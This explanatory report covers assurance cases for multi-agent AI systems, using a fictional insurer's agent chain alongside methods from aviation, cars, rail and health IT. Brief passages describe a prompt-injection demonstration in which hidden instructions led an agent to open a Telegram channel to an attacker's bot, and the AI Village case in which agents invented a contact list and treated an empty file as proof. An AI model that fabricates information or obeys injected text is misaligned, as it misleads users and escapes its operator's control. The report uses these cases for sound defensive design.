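# Assurance cases for multi-agent AI systems at component and system levels

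## Assurance cases and the parties behind a multi-agent system

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Offshore oil, rail and nuclear companies write such cases to show a regulator, a customer or their own management that a system is fit to run, and AI developers have begun to do the same. The case is harder to make when the system consists of AI agents from different companies, because no single company has all the evidence and agents that each pass their own tests can still fail as a group.

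### Claim, argument and evidence

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence and any assumptions to the claim.

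Suppose a fictional insurer has a payment agent, an AI program that pays out approved insurance claims. (An insurance claim is a policyholder's request for money, and has nothing to do with a claim in an assurance case.) A small fragment of the case for that agent might read:

- Claim: the payment agent pays nothing without a valid approval record.
- Argument: the claim holds if the payment gateway refuses every instruction that lacks a valid record, and if the agent has no way round the gateway.
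- First sub-claim: the gateway refuses such instructions. Evidence: a log of 5,000 test instructions with missing, expired or altered approvals, all of which the gateway refused.
- Second sub-claim: the agent has no other route to the insurer's bank accounts. Evidence: an audit of its access permissions.
- Assumption: the approval records are genuine.

The argument depends heavily on the last line. If something upstream writes a false approval, the gateway lets it through, and the money goes to the wrong person even though all the evidence in the fragment remains true. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, requires authors to state assumptions explicitly, as Adler and Klaes (2022) note in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the German AI-auditing project ExamAI.

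Long cases are hard to follow in prose, so many authors draw them. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its current rules. A claim, called a "goal", goes in a rectangle. In the insurer's fragment, a parallelogram below the top rectangle holds the "strategy", which briefly describes the reasoning as "argument over every route by which money can leave". Two rectangles below the parallelogram hold the sub-claims. Each sub-claim has a circle below it, the "solution", which names the test log or the audit. The assumption sits to one side in an oval marked with an A. Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by", and lines with hollow arrowheads mean "in the context of".

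The drawing must not contain loops, so a goal can never support itself, even indirectly. An assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to everything beneath it. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim deliberately left undeveloped, so an insurer can use it to show openly that a supplier has yet to provide an argument.

Drawing the argument in GSN makes its weak spots easy to find. Someone looking at the insurer's fragment can point at the strategy and ask whether refunds also go through the gateway. But the drawing does not make the argument sound. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says GSN "simply provides a means of documenting an asserted argument", and the reader has to decide whether the support is good enough.

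### From Piper Alpha to AI

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. After a transitional period that ended in November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

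That regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, but it was evaluating its own regime. Of the 21 companies in the management survey, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while most of the others credited the Cullen Report. Many managers also found the process too bureaucratic, and anyone who asks a software supplier for an assurance case should expect the same complaint.

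Many other safety standards rely on lists instead. The developer works out how much risk a function carries, looks up the measures that the standard prescribes for that level, and applies them. Adler and Klaes think this suits AI badly. The standards do not specify how effective the software measures have to be, so developers have no benchmark for a new AI measure. The numerical targets are also hard to meet. The strictest level allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learning models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Those error rates date from 2022, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models have not solved the lack of a benchmark, but an assurance case addresses it directly, because the developer must explain why the chosen measures are enough for the particular use. Adler and Klaes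 concede that a checklist is often faster and cheaper, and that people who know both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare.

The companies that train the largest models came to the idea later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

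Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more pessimistic. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects that companies would carry on much as before with a stamp of approval. He is criticizing the use of safety cases to govern frontier models. An insurer's claim is narrower because it concerns a rate of wrong payments, which the insurer can count. But the insurer's agents run on general-purpose models, so part of the difficulty remains.

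### Agents, components and the whole

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a large language model produces a plan, software carries out an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. The software that runs the loop is the harness. Additional software that gives the model tools, memory and other services is the scaffold. A program that answers a prompt without this loop does not count as an agent.

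In an assurance case, an agent is more than its model. Test results for the model alone don't cover the harness or the scaffold, and two agents on the same model can have very different permissions.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They might be linked by a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can read and write. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, since each has its own context. Reid and colleagues write that once agents are linked, the system shows behaviour that no individual agent's design fully predicts. This emergent behaviour arises from interaction and does not appear when someone examines each agent alone.

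Claims therefore come at two levels. A component-level claim covers one agent, tool or guard (a check that blocks certain actions) in isolation, while a system-level claim covers the assembled system in the setting where people use it. Evidence about components supports the system-level claim but cannot establish it alone, because some failures arise only when components interact.

Systems of this kind were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. When companies did chain agents together in customer-facing systems, the first agent typically passed the full original context to the next, which left little room for miscommunication.

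Insurance has a well-documented exception. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for spoiled food. It has seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent monitors data security, others check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent summarises all the decisions for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reported that processing time for these claims had fallen from around seven days to less than one. The company also compares the AI outputs with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early, which produces the kind of record an assurance case needs.

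### The insurer's system and its four parties

The fictional insurer uses three agents. The intake agent, from supplier A, turns the policyholder's documents into a structured file. The assessment agent, from supplier B, compares the file with the policy and writes an approval record if the insurance claim qualifies. The payment agent, which the insurer built itself, receives that record but never the original documents. It then pays, with no employee involved between approval and payment. Suppliers A and B use the same provider's model.

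The insurer aims for at most 1 insurance claim in 1,000 to end in an unauthorised payment, meaning one that its own rules did not allow. At 100,000 insurance claims a year, up to 100 such payments would still meet the target. Fully automatic payment is plausible, since Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims without human handling in 2025, though it used document recognition and field checks rather than a chain of agents.

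Adler and Klaes, writing about autonomous machinery, give each party its own top claim. The supplier of a component claims certain safety properties for that component. The manufacturer, for example of a driverless transport system with a fleet of mobile robots and ceiling cameras, claims an acceptable level of safety for the intended use. The operating company claims an acceptable level of safety for the concrete use, which can differ from the intended one. A manufacturer may have a closed warehouse in mind, while the operating company runs the robots in an open yard and has to account for the cyclists there.

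In a multi-agent AI system these three become the component builder, the integrator and the operator. The machinery scheme leaves out a fourth party, the technology provider, whose foundation model, agent framework, protocol or platform underlies the agents. Lee and colleagues explain that this party needs separate treatment because a third party that maintains a proprietary model can update it outside the system owner's control. Unlike an aircraft maker, the owner therefore cannot freeze the configuration it assured. A provider's claim is of little use unless it specifies the version it covers.

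| Party | In the example | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Technology provider | The company whose model A and B both use | This version of the model has certain stated properties, within stated limits of use |
| Component builder | Supplier A, supplier B, and the insurer for its payment agent | This agent does its own task to a stated standard, provided that its assumptions hold |
| Integrator | The insurer | In its intended use, the assembled system lets at most 1 insurance claim in 1,000 end in an unauthorised payment |
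| Operator | The insurer's claims department | With the policies, staff and customers that it really has, the department stays within that limit |

The insurer appears in three of the four rows and needs a separate claim for each role because the evidence differs. Tests of the payment agent support its claim as builder, trials of the full chain support its claim as integrator, and live payment records support its claim as operator.

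The target itself may be inadequate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, gives a standard top claim with two parts. Used within its stated scope, the system must achieve its intended outcomes, and it must not pose unacceptable risks at any point from design to disposal. The insurer's 1 in 1,000 defines unacceptable risk numerically but doesn't cover intended outcomes, so a system that rejected every insurance claim would meet the target.

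### Guarantees and assumptions

Parties who work separately need a way to say what they offer each other. In assurance work, a contract for a component consists of a guarantee, which states what the component will do, and assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the guarantee to apply. This is not the legal agreement between buyer and seller, though the two may well share some wording.

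Adler and Klaes illustrate the idea with a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. It guarantees that the report is always correct if certain assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern the data the component receives, and the makers of the components that supply the data can take responsibility for those. No component can guarantee the others. For example, if the component relies on an infrared camera, the camera has to be able to detect the worker's body heat, whatever the worker is wearing. The only way to ensure this may be to restrict what workers wear, which narrows the intended use of the whole system.

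The insurer's agents have both sorts of assumption. Supplier B might guarantee that the assessment agent approves only what the policy covers, assuming that the file matches the documents. Supplier A has to meet that assumption, and joining the two modules by contract means showing that A's guarantee is at least as strong as B's assumption. Supplier B might also assume that all the documents are typed and in English. No agent in the chain can ensure this, so the insurer has to keep handwritten invoices out or send them to a person.

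Suppliers will not always want to show how they support their guarantees. They could publish the contract and keep the argument behind it private, but Adler and Klaes warn that this has limits, because organisations know different things and so differ in their ability to find counterarguments. For example, Supplier B knows its own agent best, while the insurer knows what fraudulent invoices look like.

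Some assumptions may not appear in any supplier's contract. If the insurer relies on the assessment agent to catch the intake agent's misreadings, it assumes that the two agents do not misread the same documents. They may well do so, because they run on the same model. Supplier A cannot vouch for supplier B's agent and may not know which model it uses, so the insurer has to check this assumption.

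## Setting the system boundary and the claims to be shown

The insurer must define its system before it can argue that the system is safe. It first lists everything that can influence a payment and decides which of those items fall inside the system boundary. It then describes the conditions of use and looks for hazards before wording the top claim and the claims for each part. In practice it will repeat these steps several times, because a hazard found late often shows that the list was incomplete.

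### Listing the agents, the links and the shared medium

The insurer's list begins with its three agents and the obvious links between them: the structured file, the approval record and the payment instruction. The medium that carries those links, such as a network, a message protocol or a file system, is easier to overlook. Reid and colleagues call this medium the substrate and point out that every link needs one.

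Suppose the intake and assessment agents save their output in one claims folder, and the payment agent reads approval records from it. Any program that can write to the folder might then cause a payment, including the AI assistant that a claims handler uses to tidy documents. Productivity agents that work for different employees can similarly affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code. These links won't be in the architecture diagram because nobody designed them.

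A public experiment called the AI Village shows how a shared folder can keep an error going. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while organising an event with three other agents. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. A diagram of the messages between the agents would have left out the file.

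### Drawing the boundary

The system boundary contains the parts whose behaviour the insurer argues about in the assurance case. For anything outside that still matters, the insurer either states an assumption or builds a defence. Something usually belongs inside if it can affect the top claim and one of the parties to the case can change it, restrict it or switch it off. The claims folder meets both conditions, so it belongs inside.

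A policyholder's own AI agent can affect the top claim, but the insurer can't inspect it or switch it off. The agent therefore belongs outside the system boundary, and the boundary diagram has to show the customer portal as a place where unknown software may connect. An insurer that assumes only people will fill in the forms has drawn the boundary too narrowly. Reid and colleagues warn specifically about this mistake, because once a customer uses an AI browser or a personal agent, the system has gained an agent that the company does not control.

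A nervous insurer might instead draw a wider boundary that includes the customers' agents, the repair firms that write invoices, the banks and the model provider's training process. The top claim would cover things that none of the parties can act on. If someone found a hazard in a repair firm's invoicing software, the insurer could record it but not fix it. It is better to leave the repair firm outside the boundary and claim something the insurer can enforce, such as that its own system checks every invoice against a price list.

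The boundary can also move while the system is running. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, which hid instructions in content that an agent read. The agent set up a new chat connection, through which it then took messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. The insurer therefore needs to claim that its agents can connect only to services on an approved list. It can support that claim by hiring people to try to break the restriction.

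### What each tier of governance allows an integrator to claim

Reid and colleagues built their report around three tiers of governance, distinguished by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents when they interact. A company moves between tiers by deciding where to deploy, regardless of its technical skill.

| Tier | Who governs | What the integrator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | A result for the whole system, in a stated configuration |
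| Federated | Several organisations govern their own agents under shared rules | A result that depends on the others keeping to the rules |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole | How its own agents respond, whatever the others do |

The insurer's chain of three agents is in the singular tier, even though two come from outside suppliers. Reid and colleagues treat a company and the vendor that runs an agent for it as jointly deploying one agent, provided the company has authority over the system. The insurer can therefore put the whole chain in a test environment and measure how often it pays wrongly. But the insurer may not know how supplier B tested its agent, even though it has the authority to forbid that agent to open email.

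Now suppose the insurer joins a platform where repair firms' agents send quotes. All the participants sign an agreement and use the same message format, but none can see inside another's agent. A field labelled "authorised" might still mean "the customer agreed to the work" to the repair firm and "the insurer will pay" to the insurer. The insurer also cannot take back money or data on its own once another organisation has them, so its claim should not rely on reversing mistakes. It needs the other firms' cooperation to test the joint system. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation here, so two departments with separate agents and rules may already be in the federated tier.

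In the open tier, the insurer should claim nothing about how its counterparties behave. A test can reveal a capability in an unknown agent but can't rule one out, because the agent may perform differently afterwards. The insurer can still claim that nothing a customer submits through the portal can create an approval record. Reid and colleagues suggest narrow goals and few tools for agents in this position. They also warn that test results become outdated, and imagine a booking agent that passes its tests among a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens.

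One system can span several tiers, so the insurer should label each link with its tier. Reid and colleagues place Allianz's Project Nemo in the federated tier, alongside services whose trusted customers have agreed to terms of use. Customers belong in the open tier if the business can't identify them or can't rely on them to keep to the terms. Adding a login page can therefore change what an insurer is able to claim about the system.

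### From operating context to verification: the SACE process

For the next steps, the insurer can use a process from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, version 1.1, July 2026) divides the work into eight stages, each ending with a written piece of the argument.

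SACE is written for a single autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an insulin pump, and doesn't explicitly cover several systems that collaborate. Faulkner and Nicholson (2023) asked how engineers could assure multiple interacting agents in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*. The insurer can adapt SACE by treating the whole chain as the autonomous system and each agent as a component. This works in the singular tier, where one party can specify the whole chain.

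The top claim in SACE is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The two supporting claims are that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context. The developer has to define "sufficiently safe", and the definition can be hard to agree on. When the UK Law Commission offered the public three possible standards for driverless cars, none won a majority.

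In stage 1 the developer defines what the system does on its own, the conditions in which it does so, and the scenarios it will meet. An office robot's developer who lists "walls" without mentioning their material will miss the translucent ones that some sensors can't detect. Similarly, "documents" is too coarse for the insurer, because a typed invoice and a photograph of a handwritten one present very different problems. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

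In Stage 2, the developer looks for hazards in the system's decisions by setting out, for each decision, the true state of the world, the state the system has recorded, and the available options. Suppose a policy has lapsed but the insurer's file shows it as active. The assessment agent can approve the insurance claim, reject it or refer it to an employee, and approval is hazardous. Hawkins and colleagues leave the incorrect record out of the description of the hazard because it is only one possible cause. The agent might also approve the claim when the file correctly shows that the policy has lapsed.

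The developer next writes the "safe operating concept" (stage 3), a set of requirements on behaviour that someone outside the system could observe. For a driverless car, one requirement is to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front. Requirements on the brakes come in stage 4, when the developer passes the stage 3 requirements down to the parts and explains why they still achieve the original purpose. Stage 3 can also include a restricted mode. A shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed, and the insurer's system might keep reading documents but stop approving payments while the policy database is offline.

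In stage 5 the developer justifies the design. For instance, a backup component adds little if it is identical to the first, because both will fail on the same inputs. A design that meets every requirement can still introduce new hazards, so in stage 6 the developer uses prompt words to look for them. One of these, "erroneous but credible", fits language models especially well. An intake agent that produces a plausible wrong total is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, because the next agent would probably reject gibberish.

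Stage 7 deals with operation outside the defined context. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and is caught in sleet. Its developer must show that the robot recognises the limit, crosses it safely and has a plan for what to do beyond it. A comparable case for the insurer might be a typed invoice with handwritten corrections. The natural plan is to send it to an employee, but people who rarely take over lose practice, and people are poor at watching a machine for long periods.

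The last stage, stage 8, is verification by testing, mathematical proof or both. Tests use the real system but can't cover every situation, while a proof covers every state of a mathematical model that may not match the real system. The insurer could reasonably try to prove something about its payment gateway, but it will have to rely mainly on tests for the language models. SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the insurer needs to arrange separately for monitoring the live system.

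### Finding unsafe actions by control structure

Hawkins and colleagues list System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, among the techniques for finding hazards. It suits a chain of agents because it can find accidents in which no part breaks. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws the control structure, which shows who controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback. For each action, the analyst identifies when it would be unsafe, then works out how that could happen and writes requirements to prevent it.

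In the insurer's control structure, the claims department sets the payment rules, can suspend any agent, and receives a daily log. The assessment agent controls the payment agent by writing approval records and gets no feedback. The payment agent controls the gateway by sending instructions, and the gateway returns a confirmation for each payment. STPA considers four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the table applies them to two of the insurer's control actions.

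| How the action could be unsafe | Assessment agent approves an insurance claim | Payment agent tells the gateway to pay |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when it should | A policyholder with a valid insurance claim gets no approval | A policyholder with an approval gets no money |
| It happens when it should not | The agent approves $1,800 because the intake file misstates a total of $180 | The agent pays on a record that it has already used |
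| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent approves before a document arrives showing that a warranty covers the repair | The agent pays after the claims department has withdrawn the approval |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The approval stays valid for weeks while the facts change | Not applicable, because an instruction is a single event |

In the repeated payment case, the payment agent sends a correct instruction and the gateway pays, but the confirmation is lost in a network fault, so the agent sends the instruction again. Both instructions carry a valid approval record, and the gateway accepts both. The insurer's component-level claim, that the agent pays nothing without a valid record, is still true, but the policyholder has been paid twice. Viewed alone, the second instruction looks as safe as the first. The insurer can prevent the loss by requiring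 the gateway to accept each record only once.

The $1,800 approval has a different cause. The assessment agent applies the policy correctly to the file it receives and has no feedback that would reveal the $180 on the invoice. The insurer could require a separate check of the file against the original document before an approval takes effect.

The control structure also has no path for notifying the payment agent when an approval is withdrawn. Reid and colleagues describe a similar failure in a fictional purchasing agent. Its owner cut its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start and closed a deal above the new limit. The insurer should have the payment agent check that an approval is still valid at the moment of payment.

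STPA produces requirements but no probabilities, so it can't show that the insurer meets its target of 1 in 1,000. Its diagram separates commands from information, but language models do not reliably do so. A sentence hidden in an invoice can act as a command to the agent that reads it. The analyst should therefore treat every channel that carries free text as a possible control channel.

### Wording the top claim and the claims for each part

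A top claim is useful only if some result could show it to be false. "The system pays customers safely and responsibly" does not meet this condition. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, give a better example for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, alert the emergency services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. This limit prevents a system from scoring well by reporting fires everywhere.

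The insurer might write its own claims like this:

- In release 4 of the system, at most 1 insurance claim in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised payment, when policyholders submit typed English documents through the portal.
- Under the same conditions, the system pays at least 95% of valid insurance claims within five days.
- When a document falls outside those conditions, the system pays nothing until an employee has reviewed it.

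The second claim addresses the top row of the STPA table, which a limit on wrong payments does not cover. The third addresses operation outside the defined context, as SACE requires.

The threshold also has to be one that evidence can support, which rules out a rate of zero if the evidence is a sample of live cases. If auditors check about 3,000 randomly chosen insurance claims and find no unauthorised payment, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the auditors would recognise any unauthorised payment in the sample.

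The insurer can then divide the allowance of 10 unauthorised payments per 10,000 insurance claims among the possible causes. It might allow 3 for misread documents, 4 for wrong assessments, 1 for faults in the payment agent and 2 for faults that arise between agents. The sum is still an upper limit when two errors affect the same insurance claim, since the overlap only lowers the actual total. But it is not a valid limit if the list of causes is incomplete. The insurer can ask suppliers A and B to each support a figure for their own agent, but it must itself support the figure for faults between agents.

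### Linking the system to ethics and to the model

A case that covers only the rate of wrong payments leaves out who bears the mistakes and where in the technology they come from. The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues ("balanced, integrated and grounded") connects these questions through four kinds of module, each a self-contained part of the case. An ethics module is at the top, supported by one or more system modules based on SACE. Below each system module are modules for the AI models inside that system, some for models trained for a specific purpose and others for general-purpose models. The York group has a companion method, AMLAS, for models trained for a specific purpose.

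Habli and colleagues use a treatment for sepsis to show how to trace a hazard down through the modules. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians made large changes in 3% of cases, while an AI model trained to recommend doses recommended them in 35%. The developers changed the model's training objective to penalize large dose changes, gave the model information about relative dose changes, and retrained it. Its rate fell to 8%, still more than double the clinicians' rate.

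The insurer can't retrain its supplier's general-purpose model in this way. It can trace a hazard such as misread totals to supplier A's agent, but then has to control the hazard with instructions, checks or a narrower range of documents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny. Their template also has no separate module for interactions between systems. An integrator that gives each agent its own system module needs to add one, or the case will have nowhere to address faults between agents.

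The ethics module rests on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Its main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. The insurer's choice of boundary directly affects that distribution. Keeping handwritten invoices out of the automatic system makes the payment target easier to meet, but the people who send them wait longer for their money. If most of them are elderly, the insurer has to justify the delay or hire enough staff to remove it.

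## Dividing responsibility between suppliers, integrators and operators

Each claim in the insurer's case needs an owner who produces the evidence and answers for it. Companies that build aircraft, cars, railway signals and hospital software have divided this work between suppliers and customers for decades. Their rules differ on who signs what, but in all four industries someone close to the final use must check the suppliers' assumptions.

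### Aircraft: acceptance in four steps

Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions run on shared computers, and different companies may supply the computers and the programs. The arrangement resembles agents from several suppliers running on one model. The main guidance is DO-297, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2005. It divides the work into six tasks. The last two deal with later changes and with reuse, while the first four lead up to the initial approval:

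1. Module acceptance covers a piece of the shared platform, such as a processor with its operating system. (A module here is equipment, and has nothing to do with the modules of an assurance case.)
2. Application acceptance covers one program that runs on the platform.
3. System acceptance covers the platform with its whole set of programs.
4. Aircraft integration covers the system as installed.

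The US Federal Aviation Administration will not grant acceptance at a higher level until everything below it has been accepted, according to its *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013).

The platform's supplier has to state its "usage domain". EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, defines this as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must respect if the module is to keep its stated characteristics. The list is the assumptions half of a contract. The supplier of each program checks the program against the list in task 2, and the integrator checks the whole set in task 3. Both checks are needed because six programs that each fit within the platform's memory may not all fit at once.

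In the United States, the developer of an aircraft module or program can ask the FAA for an acceptance letter. A manager signs for each technical discipline, such as software, to attest that the component meets its requirements. An attached data sheet lists the developer's assumptions, the component's limitations and the work left for the integrator. The FAA then signs the letter. Another aircraft project can reuse the component without a new review of the detailed evidence, although the FAA may still ask to see that evidence. The FAA does not issue these letters for integrated systems or their installation, so the applicant has to make that part of the argument again for each aircraft.

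Any change to the component invalidates its letter, and the FAA can cancel the letter if the component contributes to an accident. Accepted software must also stay on the same target hardware, and the FAA warns that a processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same hardware. An AI supplier that followed this rule could not apply its test results to a new model release just because the release had a familiar name.

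EASA does not issue acceptance letters, so a supplier can get formal credit for a component only through an equipment authorisation. Even an authorised platform may be unsuitable for a particular system. The applicant (the company seeking approval for the aircraft or its avionics) must therefore show that each component is integrated in line with its usage domain and limitations, however much credit the component already has. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft replacement for the 2013 circular, states this requirement in almost the same words. The two regulators have differed over whether to give component suppliers a certificate, but both require the applicant to check that the component fits.

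The insurer can adopt the order of approval and the signatures used in avionics, but not the separation between programs that makes them efficient. Avionics platforms keep programs strictly apart, so an integrator can add one without reverifying all the others. Agents that pass free text to each other lack this separation, so a new agent may undermine the evidence for the agents already there.

### Cars: components built on assumptions

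The FAA accepts a component only as part of an actual aircraft project, but the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed before anyone knows which car it will go into. The supplier makes assumptions about what the component will have to do and what its surroundings will be like, then designs and tests it on that basis. For instance, the maker of a brake sensor might assume that the car's computer will detect a lost signal within 50 milliseconds.

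The carmaker has to check that assumption when it installs the sensor. If the computer in fact takes 200 milliseconds, the carmaker can change the computer, ask for a different sensor, or show that the delay is harmless. *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering* (Conmy and Bate, 2014) noted that ISO 26262 recognised the need to manage mismatched assumptions but gave no guidance on how to do it, so engineers have to work that out for each mismatch.

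When the supplier has a known customer, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement. Before the work starts, the carmaker and the supplier record which of them will carry out each safety activity, which documents they will exchange, and who the safety manager is on each side. Both companies commit to the agreement, and no regulator has to approve it. Its main benefit is that the two sides discover early if each expected the other to do a particular test.

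The insurer needs both arrangements. Supplier A adapts its intake agent for the insurer, so the two can negotiate an interface agreement. The model provider has many customers and probably doesn't know this one, so its model is a component out of context. Supplier A must check whether reading repair invoices falls within the model's stated limits of use, and its agreement with the insurer should explicitly make it responsible for that check. Otherwise, Supplier A may assume that any large provider's model is good enough, and the insurer may assume that Supplier A has checked.

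### Railways: generic and specific cases

The European railway signalling standard, EN 50129, distinguishes three kinds of safety case. A generic product case might cover a train detector, a generic application case might cover the detector's use at level crossings, and a specific application case might cover a single crossing. The European standards body CENELEC approved a new edition in April 2026. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) gives countries until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so engineers will encounter both editions for some time.

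Generic cases are meant to save work. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation advises applicants to consider whether they might reuse a product on later projects, because it sees standard "building blocks" as a way to minimise reassessment. CENELEC likewise wants railways in one country to accept generic products and generic applications approved in another, but not specific applications, because these depend too much on local conditions.

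Under the CRR's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* (2021), a generic case is not enough to put equipment into service in Ireland, because only a specific case can support an authorisation. The specific case may cite generic cases to avoid repeating their work, but each chapter must state the constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats. For equipment going into service, the applicant must also prepare the case under the approved safety management system of a railway company that runs trains or manages the track. An expert then reviews the case for completeness and plausibility, and the applicant sends the review to the CRR with the case.

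The railway company must therefore check the supplier's assumptions through its safety system, and outsiders check them again afterwards. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists an independent safety assessment of both the equipment and its safety case as a condition for considering an application for approval. EN 50129 generally leaves open which company does which task, as long as the roles that must be independent stay independent.

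For the insurer, the model provider's documentation corresponds to a generic product case, and Supplier B's case for an agent that assesses home repairs would be a generic application case. Neither covers the insurer's own policies, documents and customers, so the insurer still has to write the specific case, however good the other two are.

### Health IT: two safety cases for one product

English health IT comes closest to the insurer's situation, because manufacturers and the organisations that use their products have separate standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that deploy their systems. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the manufacturer must manage clinical risk throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer,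 while the deploying organisation must assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the system.

The safety officer is a clinician who approves the safety case for their own organisation, so one system can have two separately approved safety cases. A manufacturer might show that its prescribing software displays every dose correctly. The hospital has to find out whether the software still works safely when nurses share a login on a busy ward. If the manufacturer assumed individual logins, the hospital's safety officer is the person who ought to notice.

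NHS England also checks some products centrally. According to its *Clinical Safety*, the supplier submits a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's Clinical Safety Group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" once it has signed these off and the other assessments are complete. This process covers the supplier's side, and the hospital still has its own duties under DCB0160.

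The legal status of DCB0129 and DCB0160 is changing. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. However, NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has since strengthened the law so that new information standards can impose a duty to comply (since July 2025) and extend it to IT suppliers (since February 2026). The next versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 will probably use both powers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

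Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Every group wanted the standards to remain mandatory but identified critical gaps in them, including AI governance, complex interactions between systems, and collaboration across organisations. An insurer can copy the idea of paired safety cases, but the standards don't explain how to apply it to a chain of agents from several companies.

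### The EU AI Act's duties along the supply chain

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system develops it or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the "deployer" uses it. These roles correspond roughly to the integrator and the operator. The insurer assembled its system for its own use, so it would be both provider and deployer. The Act treats the company behind a general-purpose model separately.

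Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate, hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and tools, specifying the information, access and help that the provider needs in order to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not.

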